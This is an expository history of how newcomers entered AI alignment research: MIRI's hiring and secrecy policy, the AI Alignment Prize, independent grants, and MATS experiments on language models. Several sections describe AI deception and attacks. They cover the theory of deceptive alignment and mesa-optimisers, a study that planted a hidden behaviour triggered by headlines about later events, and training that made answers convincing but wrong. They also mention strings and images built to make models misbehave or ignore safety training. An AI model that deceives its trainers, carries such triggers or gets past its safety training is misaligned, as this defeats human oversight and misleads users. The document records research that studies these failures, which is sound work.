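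People who got jobs had less reason to publish their experiences, so these two cases may make the process look worse than it usually was. Still, they fit Shlegeris's description of the process as slow. MIRI liked to know people fairly well before offering them a job, and he had come to think that internships and trials were worth the extra time.

### Interns and retraining grants

MIRI spent about $170,000 on its nine 2018 interns, six in the summer and three later in the year, or roughly $7,500 for each month an intern stayed. It deliberately paid more because engineers in particular had other good offers. By May 2019 MIRI had made formal offers to two of the three interns it wanted to hire, and hoped at least one would join by the end of the year. For a newcomer, an internship was one of the few ways to see the closed research before committing to a job.

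MIRI also helped people who might never work for it. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for the AI Safety Retraining Program, which supported technically skilled people for three to six months while they prepared to move into alignment work. MIRI granted $54,000 to two people that year. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the non-profit Partnership on AI.

By November 2019, three people had received grants. Shlegeris had met all of them while recruiting. Two had finished, and each had reproduced several published results in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks using rewards. One then found a job in AI safety, and the other took a job in data science and hoped to move into safety later.

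Three people are too few to judge a programme by, but what they studied is interesting. A beginner who reproduces a published result can check it against the paper and show it to any employer. Beginners couldn't practise this way on MIRI's new directions, because almost nobody outside MIRI could read about them.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI said in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

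One reason MIRI kept research private was that alignment research might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for a number, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2, instead of one rounded value. This shows how large the rounding error could be but does not make the calculation any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though the theory cannot do this by itself.

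MIRI did not know which of the two its discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out. Soares accepted that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, since MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect how it was developed. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little time.

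Soares and others noticed that this worry also made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone understood that no idea would leave without a long process, researchers reported thinking more freely, because they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

The remaining reasons were more practical. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas. He compared these ideas to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore. He also said MIRI was no longer trying to build up the field, because others were already doing a great deal of that.

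The argument about danger is reasonable within its limits, because a group cannot take back a paper once others have read it. The claim that secrecy would speed up research is harder to assess, since the evidence was researchers' reports about their own thinking, and outsiders could not compare the researchers' output before and after the change.

MIRI acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks. The first it listed was "a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", because sharing less meant fewer chances to try working with people and see who worked well together. It promised to work hard to offset this. It also expected less feedback from visitors, more difficulty raising money, and extra work to keep things private. MIRI said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. It could accept them by then partly because money had become less scarce.

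### What a beginner lost

Because the problem of logical uncertainty was public, Garrabrant could start on it before he had any contact with MIRI. Nobody could enter MIRI's new research directions this way. An engineer in 2019 could learn Haskell and some type theory, as Shlegeris advised, but could not attempt one of the problems and send in an answer.

MIRI suggested that prospective engineers read mostly about its outlook, including Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and his Harry Potter novel. Arthur read some of MIRI's writing and attended the workshop, but still had no idea what the job would involve and by then felt it would be in bad taste to ask. When Arthur asked how to help with alignment, a staff member recommended reading the Alignment Forum and writing down any ideas. This was sensible advice for someone interested in the public problems, but it did not prepare applicants for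 the research MIRI kept private.

Secrecy also affected older problems. In 2018, Soares announced that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about trusting one's successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer spending much time on papers. Until it appeared, students working on the problem would know that a solution existed but couldn't learn from it or build on it. MIRI acknowledged that withholding results could lead others to duplicate its work.

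Closed work also left people with less to show for their time. A graduate student usually leaves a project with a thesis or paper that employers can read, but someone who spent two years on MIRI's private research might have only a job title and a reference. This probably mattered less to experienced programmers, whom employers can test directly, than to young theorists hoping for an academic post. Even an established programmer like Kmett did much of his work on the periphery of MIRI's projects. He wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work in private, because he needed more outside feedback.

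Secrecy also made it harder for MIRI to assess applicants. When Eisenstat disproved Garrabrant's conjecture at a weekend workshop in 2015, MIRI saw what he could do on one of its own problems. If a problem was secret, MIRI had to rely on a quiz, interviews and an unrelated project, or bring the person inside before seeing them work on it. This may explain some of the slowness that frustrated applicants.

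Soares fairly answered part of this complaint by noting that people often misread MIRI's papers anyway, so the average reader may have lost little. But recruiting depends on unusual readers, and a few of them can change a group of MIRI's size. MIRI also still published some of its work, including "Embedded Agency", exercises and many posts on agent foundations, and it aimed its summer programmes at mathematicians interested in that work. Someone who preferred mathematics to software therefore had more to read and more ways to be noticed, although MIRI most wanted to hire engineers.

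### The new directions fail

In late 2019 MIRI thought the new research was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later it was much more pessimistic, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for approaches with better odds. Soares wrote in the strategy update that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

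Soares did not know whether the problem was how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Outsiders knew even less, because they had only the word of the people who had led the new directions, whereas after the 2016 review they could read the papers and dispute the verdict. Soares's negative report on his own project is easier to believe than a positive one would have been, but other researchers could learn almost nothing from it.

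The decision also affected people who had joined to do this work. Some left because MIRI was moving away from the research that suited them, while others tried to save that research or turned to different experiments. In November 2019 Shlegeris had suggested, with some embarrassment, that it might be worth taking a job programming in Haskell just for the chance that MIRI would later want to hire you. Thirteen months later MIRI was cutting back the research that had made Haskell so useful, a risk that applicants could not have judged from outside.

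MIRI continued its agent foundations and other programmes, and published new mathematical work in 2020. But most of this research was also private by default, and MIRI cautioned that its public work did not represent all of its research.

### Money, fit and secrecy

Before 2017, money clearly limited MIRI's hiring. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy gave it only a third of what MIRI had hoped to spend each year on new researchers. Once MIRI had more money, it could pay interns competitive wages, raise salaries that had been well below market rates, and run workshops to find candidates.

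MIRI's hiring rose much less than its spending. Its research staff grew by about two people a year between the end of 2013 and the end of 2016, and it hired about six people in 2018 and 2019, or about three a year. Its annual spending more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, when it passed $7.4 million, though some of that paid for moving staff during the pandemic. The hiring comparison is rough, because the earlier figure is net growth and the later one counts new hires, but it suggests that lack of money was no longer the main limit on hiring.

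The harm to fundraising that MIRI expected from secrecy is also hard to see. By December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. In the discussion of a later forum post, *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that MIRI had a "massive pile of funding" and was desperate for more useful research. He thought money could not easily buy such research, but said he did not know why. He had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried something like recruiting on LinkedIn without success, though he was unsure of the details.

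MIRI's recruiter attributed the hiring shortfall after 2017 to poor fit, which probably explains much of it. MIRI needed strong programmers because of the work itself. It needed people who could direct themselves partly because it lacked managers, much as agent foundations had lacked supervisors. Recruits also had to understand the whole project before they could be useful. This was harder when they could not study the project in advance, so secrecy may have caused part of what looked like poor fit.

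It is impossible to say how large that part was, because extra money, new research directions, the search for engineers and the closed policy all arrived within about two years. The money also helped make the secrecy possible. Agent foundations might have served as a comparison, since more of it stayed public, but it needed different people and MIRI was not trying to expand it as fast. The pandemic halted hiring in 2020, the same year MIRI's leaders lost hope in the new directions.

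It would be useful to know how many candidates withdrew because they could not find out what they would work on. MIRI's review of 2018 reports how many workshop participants joined or became interns, but not how many good candidates declined or why.

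## Newcomers who did contribute: interns, prize winners and independents

In the summer of 2018, while MIRI was looking for engineers to join its private research, one of its interns began a public paper that gave alignment researchers several terms they still use. Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at Harvey Mudd College in California. He had been a software intern at Yelp and Google and had written a programming language, Coconut, but his CV lists no earlier alignment research. According to that CV, Hubinger had the idea for the paper and organised a group to write it. (The CV dates the internship to 2017, when it also places him at Google, but MIRI's review of 2018 points to the later year.)

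Three of Hubinger's co-authors, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, came from outside MIRI. The fifth author was Garrabrant. Hubinger and Skalse both attended the 2018 summer programme. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts that participants wrote there in a single day, including one by Skalse.

### A trained system with a goal of its own

Suppose someone searches through a huge number of programs for one that plays noughts and crosses well. The first decent programs may follow rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square. A better one may look ahead through the possible moves and pick the best, in which case the search has found a program that itself does a search.

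In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the same thing happens when gradient descent adjusts a neural network to raise a score its programmers chose. If the finished network works by searching for plans that rate highly on some measure, it is an optimiser too, and its measure may differ from the programmers' score. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

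Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that aims for doors earns the same reward as one that aims for red things. The agent then faces a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it learned to aim for doors, it goes to a blue door, but if it learned to aim for red things, it finds its way just as skilfully to a red object.

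This differs from the usual failure, in which a program meets something unfamiliar and does badly. Hubinger and colleagues divided the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a score that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system's own goal to match that score. Someone could solve outer alignment completely and still end up with the agent that likes red.

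They defined an optimiser by whether it searches internally for ways to achieve an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about alignment research. Two systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, so he thought studying their behaviour could not reveal which of them training was likely to produce.

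The most worrying case is what the paper calls deceptive alignment. A system with the wrong goal might work out that it is in training and will be changed if it shows that goal. Its best plan is then to do what the trainers want until they can no longer correct it. On AXRP, Hubinger compared the possible systems to people God might select for living by the Bible. Jesus already shares God's aims, and Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal cares about neither, but he follows the Bible because he knows God selects for it. A Pascal can have almost any goal, which suggests there are many more possible Pascals than Luthers.

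Filan reasonably objected that training adjusts a system according to past results, so it is hard to see how it could produce a system that cares about what happens after the adjustment. Hubinger answered that a system that has learned to collect red things, and then discovers that there are more elsewhere, will probably want those too, because nothing in its training gave it a reason to distinguish between them. He admitted that this was "a very hand-wavy argument" and that the question was wide open.

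The paper has few proofs and no experiments. In 2021 Hubinger was fairly confident that trained systems would contain some kind of search, but less confident that they would have one coherent goal, and he knew that nobody had an example of deception. He still guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from inner alignment failures, though he said he had no clear analysis to support the guess. He also argued that researchers could not wait for observations, since a system that deceived people well would reveal nothing until it was too late. If he was right, theory had to come first, and for the time being other people could judge it only by how plausible it sounded.

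### How the paper came together and what followed

Hubinger's CV lists Paul Christiano as his supervisor for his next internship, at OpenAI in 2019, but lists no supervisor for the paper. Garrabrant was the only author with a research post at MIRI, and the note on authorship lists the other four as equal contributors. MIRI paid for the research. The authors thanked 14 people for comments on drafts, including Christiano, Abram Demski, Jan Leike and Buck Shlegeris. Most newcomers who posted their ideas online could not have got half as many experienced readers.

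The subject suited a student because seeing the problem did not require years of studying logic. Hubinger had taken courses in machine learning and neural networks the previous autumn and had trained an agent to find a house in a Minecraft snowstorm. The topic was also fairly new, so a clear set of definitions was a contribution. Hubinger told Filan that the group had set out to create a lot of terminology, and the paper ends with a glossary.

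During his internship, he also worked on a confidential type theory project using the theorem prover Lean. No further details of that project are public. The paper was online in June 2019, a month after he graduated.

The paper accounted for most of the grade MIRI gave its 2018 work on subsystem alignment. At OpenAI, Hubinger wrote an answer to Christiano's long-standing open question of whether the simplest circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. He joined MIRI as a research fellow that November. In 2020 he compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and judged each partly on inner and outer alignment. Mikulik and Skalse later wrote about related questions, such as which solutions neural networks tend to learn.

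Hubinger soon mentored three people at MIRI, one of whom, Mark Xu, wrote *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is a form of gradient descent.) Within about two years of Hubinger's earlier paper, a newcomer could start from a question that another newcomer had made clear. Newcomers to logical uncertainty had no such starting point until Garrabrant found his criterion in 2016.

Other interns made smaller contributions, some of them in the mathematical core of agent foundations. MIRI's list of its public work in 2018 includes six posts by Alex Appel, more than by most of the permanent staff, and two by another intern, Alex Mennen. Some of Appel's posts are about how programs can cooperate. So newcomers could work on the older problems too, though fewer people outside MIRI took up this work.

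### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI more intelligent than humans (*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, 2017). Newcomers could enter without a job, an internship or travel. Christiano funded the prize and had the final say on the winners. Entries could be of any length and address technical, philosophical or strategic questions, but they had to be first published online during the contest. Work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems qualified only if it bore on more powerful ones.

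The organisers also let professionals enter. When someone asked whether professionals should choose not to enter, the organisers said they did not want to exclude experts.

| Round | Dates | Entries | Awards | Total | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Garrabrant |
| 2 | Jan–Mar 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter |
| 3 | Apr–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy |
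| 4 | July–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Alex Turner; Demski and Garrabrant |

The four rounds paid out $60,000. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the rounds add up to $60,000. MIRI's researchers and associates won three of the five first prizes and about $28,000 altogether. Everitt and Hutter, who won the second round, were hardly beginners either, since Hutter had invented AIXI.

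Some people without a post in the field won smaller awards. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2018) in *Announcement*, listed two of the six first-round winners as unaffiliated. They were John Maxwell, for a proposal the judges did not like as a whole but found philosophically interesting, and Mennen, for posts on how one agent might make itself understandable to another and on how to learn a simple agent's goals. Mennen said he had the second idea at the 2017 summer programme. In the second round Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave $1,000 to Alex Zhu, who had been to a MIRI workshop the year before. Mennen and Zhu were both MIRI interns that summer, and both had begun to enter the field before they won.

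The clearest evidence that the prize produced new work comes from the professionals. Garrabrant's winning entry sorted the failures that come under Goodhart's law into types. He said that a fifth of it had sat in his drafts folder for months, that he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public. Kosoy disliked publishing anything without a theorem in it, and doubted that she would have written her winning essay, an account of her whole research agenda, if not for the prize. The research group ALTER later based another prize on that essay, offering $50,000, with the possibility of a research job, for the best contribution to the agenda by October 2023.

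Some readers objected to paying people for work they were already doing. One saw no point in awarding a prize to Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper, which had clearly been under way before the contest. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted good alignment work to be paid for reliably, and that if judges rewarded only work the prize had caused, every winner would have to pretend it had caused theirs. That is a sound reason to reward existing work, but doing so doesn't particularly help beginners.

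Beginners may have gained more from the feedback than from the money. The organisers commented on many entries by email, including losing ones, and Slepnev published a summary of his typical feedback. Maxwell wrote that a thoughtful comment could be almost more rewarding than a payment. Another reader said the contest prompted him to put some real effort into alignment for the first time, because he took it as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

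The fourth round drew only ten entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) closed the contest in the last results post, *Announcement*, because participation had kept falling. In the discussion, one organiser attributed the early turnout to novelty and doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. After hearing from readers, he decided that a prize for the best work was the wrong way to bring people in, because beginners needed gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest. He thought a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might do better.

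Readers agreed that mentors were scarce. But one researcher, evidently Kosoy, offered about four hours a week to people interested in her agenda and asked how to let them know. She had been a MIRI associate for three years by then. At least a little of the shortage arose because mentors and students had no regular way to find each other.

A later contest, the ELK prize, drew many more people. It asked for solutions to a single stated problem, how to get an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. More money and a larger field must explain much of the increase. The definite question probably helped too, because entrants knew what would count as an answer.

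### Alex Turner and side effects

Turner is the best evidence that a newcomer could win the prize. When he won his first award in the third round, he was a graduate student at Oregon State University working on the computer-aided design of molecules. He later wrote that he had thought about alignment for five to ten hours a week over a few months, and also on walks, in the shower and during dull classes. He developed the winning idea for an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and reused it as his final project in a statistics course.

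Turner's problem came from the 2016 list "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A robot told to fetch something may break a vase on the way, because nobody told it to care about vases, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. He says he thought of his first idea, whitelisting, within an hour of considering the list. In whitelisting, the designer lists the kinds of change that are allowed and penalises the rest.

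Demski pointed out that an agent that loses points for unlisted changes may try to stop anyone from making them, a flaw called clinginess. Turner expected to spend the whole summer on this objection, but he found an answer in about five hours by thinking through scenarios on a flight to Portland. He spent another eight hours formalising it and tidying the presentation.

His entry for the fourth round took a different approach, attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main goal and also an auxiliary one, which it does not pursue. The designer penalises it for changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal if it tried. In symbols, an action *a* in situation *s* earns

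R(s,a) − λ × |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)| ÷ Q(s,∅)

where R is the ordinary reward, Q is how much auxiliary reward the agent could still collect afterwards, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the quickest way through is to shove the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. Doing nothing would leave the agent able to collect 10 points of auxiliary reward, while shoving the box would leave it able to collect only 6. With λ at 1, the penalty for the shove is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4 points. A slightly longer route that leaves the box movable carries almost no penalty, so the agent goes around. The auxiliary goal need not be anything people want, because an agent that closes off options will usually damage its ability to pursue many goals, including ones that nobody thought to write down.

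The penalty also applies to gains, so an action that would raise the 10 points to 15 incurs a penalty of 0.5. One of the original worries about very capable systems was that they would gather more resources or influence than their tasks require, and this rule gives an agent a reason not to. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) reported cautious behaviour of this kind in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Experiments in grid worlds cannot settle whether the penalty would restrain a system much more capable than its designers.

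Turner got the internship, and in January 2019 CHAI announced that its former intern had won first prize (CHAI, 2019). By the time he appeared on AXRP (2021), he was writing his doctorate on such questions under Prasad Tadepalli. The doctorate gave him a supervisor, a salary and a route to a degree, which an intern at MIRI lacked, but less freedom than this may suggest. In early 2019 he had no research funding during term and worked as a teaching assistant.

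He also chose a problem where, unusually, he could turn his conceptual ideas into a formula and run it. A reader who knew nothing about MIRI's view of AI could see whether the agent left the box alone.

### Paying independents

A few newcomers had neither an institution nor a prize. The main source of money for them was the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism movement that also supported MIRI, with two grants totalling $529,000 in 2018. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth passed on how one of its managers saw the matter in 2021. Wentworth had received grants himself but did not speak for the fund. To get money for alignment research, an applicant usually needed one of these:

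- an application showing that they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, which was rare
- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
- public writing that showed the same understanding, such as posts or comments on LessWrong.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to take the third route. A reference took time to earn, especially for people far from the San Francisco area, and most people wrote their applications like academic grant proposals. The manager wished they would write as if explaining their plans to him in an email. Wentworth advised people to publish their intuitions as well as their results, put examples first and avoid dense mathematics, which even technical readers skipped. After that, the application took about a day and the decision about a month.

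The standard was lower than it may sound. Wentworth guessed that a large majority of those who could clearly explain the main problems and how they meant to solve them got funding. In a reply to a reader, he described comparing views with Hubinger, who by then was evaluating grant applications. They disagreed about what mattered most in alignment and expected to rank the applicants differently, but thought they would mostly agree on who deserved any money. Each was willing to fund a project that made sense on a view he considered wrong but plausible. So the lack of a shared framework was less of an obstacle to getting a first grant.

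Wentworth had not been to graduate school, though he thought his undergraduate courses were much like a doctoral programme. He was already writing on LessWrong and working on problems about agency before he left his data science job. Over the next year or so he tried several things, settled on alignment and got his first grant in late 2019. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, which few others in the field knew. By 2021 he was 29, earning about $90,000 a year and choosing his own research. He believed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they wanted could make the same move in a few months.

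Wentworth recommended that more modest readers look at the story of a commenter called Steve, who had taken up alignment as a hobby in March 2019. Steve had a full-time job and children, and hoped only to write useful comments on other people's posts. He gave an introductory talk, blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, then blogged about better ones for around a year. The fund rejected his application and told him what was missing, but he had little time to follow the advice. Someone passed the application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. He had kept his job throughout, so the rejection did not cost him his income.

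### When good work is hard to show

Funders who cannot test an applicant directly need legible evidence, whose quality they can check without sharing the applicant's background. In 2023, a software engineer who wanted to do alignment research described what it was like to lack such evidence. Theory no longer dominated the field by then, but the advice he had received was essentially Wentworth's, to write in public until someone notices.

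He had a computer science degree, a minor in mathematics and a job, but he thought none of these was impressive enough for a group like MIRI. He thought his real strengths were learning fast, having ideas and thinking clearly, and he knew of no test for those. After a day's work he rarely had the energy to write. He most wanted a partner who knew more formal mathematics.

He also worried that publishing his better ideas might do harm by helping people build more powerful AI. MIRI had given the same reason for keeping its research private, but it had donors who already trusted it. An unknown applicant who did the same would have nothing to show a funder. He considered proving himself through a technical project or public study notes instead, but concluded that a project would take time from original research and that study notes would mostly show he was diligent.

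This is his own view of his talents, and a funder might have judged them differently. He was still hopeful, and was about to start an online programme in which Wentworth taught. His complaint is plausible, though, because public writing favours people who write easily, have spare time and have ideas they feel free to publish, and these are not quite the same people as those who would do good theory. For a fund with a few managers and many applications, public writing was probably still a fairer test than a degree or a personal connection.

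### What the successful cases share

| | Training beforehand | Supervisor | Length of effort | How others recognised the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Undergraduate in mathematics and computer science; software internships | None named; Garrabrant was a co-author | About a year from internship to paper | Comments from established researchers; a post at MIRI |
| Turner | Graduate student in another subject | None in alignment at first; later Tadepalli | A few months of spare time before the first award | Two prizes; a CHAI internship; a doctorate |
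| Wentworth | Broad undergraduate science; data science job | None | About a year before the first grant | Public posts; grants |
| Steve | By his own account, no great qualifications | None | Over a year as a hobby before seeking funding | Blog posts; a rejected application that reached another funder |

None of the four began by working through MIRI's list of open problems in logic. Hubinger and Turner worked on questions related to machine learning, and Wentworth brought tools from other sciences. Garrabrant did take up one of the central logical problems as an outsider, and needed more than two years to get a job at MIRI. Newcomers seem to have had the best chance at the edges of the field, where experienced people had not yet spent years and a good course or a useful hobby could give someone an advantage.

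All of them also found readers. Demski's criticism led to Turner's second piece, and Hubinger's readers included Garrabrant and many commenters. Wentworth and Steve found readers by posting in public for a long time. Nobody assigned any of them a task, and all but Hubinger supported themselves while they found out whether they could do the work. Anyone who needed a well-defined first problem, or a salary from the first month, would have had a much harder time.

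These cases show that people new to conceptual research could contribute to it. They are weaker evidence about beginners in the ordinary sense, since at least three of the four people had solid technical training before they started. Four people are also far too few to show how often newcomers succeeded.

### The people who stopped

People who gave up rarely wrote about it, so the evidence on them is thin. A little comes from the comments under Wentworth's post. One commenter, in the seventh year of a doctorate, warned others against starting with vague hopes of working on alignment and ending up with a thesis that was very unlikely to be useful for it. A 50-year-old independent researcher cautioned that good new ideas might attract no interest on the forum and told readers not to stake their self-worth on it. Another reader, who had given notice at his job and had enough savings for three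 years, asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to the work. Wentworth called this a tough question because researchers disagreed even about which research was good. He suggested 12 to 16 weeks for a serious attempt.

The prize gives the only rough count. Slepnev refused a losing entrant's request for a list of all first-round submissions because he thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. So there is no official record of the others, though many linked to their entries in public comments. At least one of them submitted a new entry in the second round, early this time so he could get advice before the deadline.

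Turner estimated that about 30 people who would not otherwise have attempted alignment research had tried the contest early on and then become discouraged. This was a guess, because he simply subtracted the number of entries in the last round from the number in the first. Some of the missing entrants may have carried on elsewhere, and others may have submitted something they had already written. He thought people became discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could realistically hope to write. He had felt this himself in the second round, and thought he would probably have stopped too if the prize had been his only reason to continue.

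## How language models opened new ways in

Alex Turner tested his penalty for side effects by building a small grid world with a box in it and watching what the agent did. Most alignment questions could not be tested this way before 2020, because they concerned systems that could reason, plan or mislead people, and nobody had such a system to experiment on.

Language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, began to give newcomers systems they could study. In June 2020 OpenAI started selling outsiders access to its model GPT-3, charging by the amount of text it processed. In 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released smaller models that anyone could download and retrain. None of these models was smarter than a human, but they followed instructions roughly and repeated falsehoods, and one person with a small budget could test how they behaved.

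### Testing older ideas

In 2021 Hubinger knew of no example of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only until people can no longer correct it. In 2024 Sara Price and Arjun Panickssery, both fellows at MATS, built a crude stand-in for it with two other researchers. MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. The team reasoned that developers can train and test a model only on past events, so news of later events is a sign that the model is in use. They trained language models to switch to a hidden behaviour when given headlines about later events.

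According to MATS's page on that summer's cohort, existing models could already tell past events from future ones, and simple classifiers could do so from the models' internal activations with 90% accuracy. Standard training to be helpful, harmless and honest removed a hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted. The training worked less well on behaviours with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, their result is not evidence that deception would arise on its own. But they could measure whether a particular safety method removed the behaviour, which they could not have done by argument alone.

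In another paper from the same cohort, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human judgements, as Christiano and others had done with simple agents in 2017. They then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24% on questions about a text and by 18% on programming problems.

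### Why beginners could take part

Experiments on language models were easy to divide among researchers. In the summer of 2024 several MATS fellows worked on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding readable concepts inside a model. Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann changed the way researchers train them. Kola Ayonrinde and Michael Pearce proposed a new standard for choosing between them, and Adam Karvonen and Can Rager built an automatic way to score them. Each pair could start from published work without waiting for the others, whereas work on logical uncertainty had depended on Garrabrant to choose the smaller targets.

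Work on language models also produced results quickly. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry task set by Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models. Applicants spent about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem and showed him their progress. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that a MATS fellow helped build, gives another rough measure. In 71 eight-hour attempts, human experts made some progress 82% of the time and matched or beat a strong reference solution 24% of the time. Beginners would have been slower, but for comparison, Garrabrant's local group had worked on the Benford test for six months without finding an answer.

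Much of the skill needed came from outside alignment. MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming ability, and 40% of the scholars it accepted that winter had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Asked what they would otherwise have done, 21% of the scholars mentioned a job at a technology company that did no alignment work. MIRI's engineers had also arrived with ordinary programming skills, but they had to learn a private research programme that hardly anyone outside could study.

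A good programmer was not necessarily a good researcher, however. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process and found that, in three cohorts, the coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those people. One reason may be that mentors rated only the people who got in, and differences within such a selected group are small. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. So a programme could easily test programming skill, but it still had to guess at research ability, much as MIRI had.

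Outsiders could also check the results. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, fellows in MATS's Summer 2022 cohort, found odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave, sometimes by insulting the user. Anyone with access to a model could type one in and see how it responded. Failed experiments were useful as well, whereas a MIRIx group that failed to find a proof usually had nothing comparable to show. Dan Valentine and James Chua worked with a larger team that tried to design images that would make one model ignore its safety training and then work on others. The team tested more than 40 models and found that such images hardly ever carried over. It published this negative result, along with 18 models it had trained for the purpose.

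Finally, there were many more jobs. MIRI hired three research staff in 2018. By early 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had safety teams, and they were the employers MATS scholars most wanted to meet at a careers event. A MATS organiser said this was partly because these companies had some of the world's leading teams in the fields most scholars had chosen.

### A first experiment and a first theorem

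Leask and Bussmann's project is a fair example of what a newcomer could do in a summer. A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers. People can rarely interpret a single number, because the model mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of features, and researchers want it to rebuild each list accurately from only a few of them. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as text in French.

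The usual version, called TopK, keeps the same number of features for every word. Leask and Bussmann, whose mentor was Nanda, tried fixing only the average, in a method called BatchTopK. Suppose the limit is three features per word, and one word has features of strength 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 while another has features of strength 4, 1 and 1. TopK keeps 9, 8 and 7 for the first word and all three for the second. BatchTopK pools the two words and keeps the six strongest features, five from the first word and one from the second. Both methods keep six features, but BatchTopK replaces the two that hardly mattered with the first word's 6 and 5.

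They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. BatchTopK rebuilt the lists more accurately than TopK on both. It did about as well as JumpReLU, one of the best methods at the time, and was simpler to use because researchers could set the average number of features directly instead of finding it by expensive trial and error. Leask and Bussmann released their code so others could repeat the comparison. The MATS research phase that summer lasted ten weeks, but MATS does not record how many days the project took.

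Someone who started on logical uncertainty in 2014 had no existing method to modify and no score to beat. They had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like, and they could test an idea only by finding a proof or a counterexample. After each training run, Leask and Bussmann could compare their score with one that other researchers already accepted.

The comparison overstates the experiment's scope, because BatchTopK improved one tool while Garrabrant eventually found a new standard for the whole problem. Karvonen and Rager, in the same cohort, described the lack of good measures for sparse autoencoders as a major obstacle, since most earlier work had relied on indirect ones. A beginner could therefore show that a method scored better without showing that it made any AI system safer. The reviewers of MIRI's papers in 2016 had faced a similar problem, since a result could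 be correct without being important.

Newcomers to theory are also better off than they were in 2014. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme had a stream on agent foundations under Abram Demski, Garrabrant's old collaborator. By default, each fellow met him alone for an hour a week and joined a two-hour group meeting, which provided the regular supervision that Garrabrant had lacked. Fellows chose a topic by the second week. The stream still asked for an unusual combination of skills. It rated fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill" and warned that a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems were useful. A neighbouring stream on controlling untrustworthy AI systems asked for an interest in AI safety and solid skills in Python, a common programming language.

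### Redwood Research and its bootcamp

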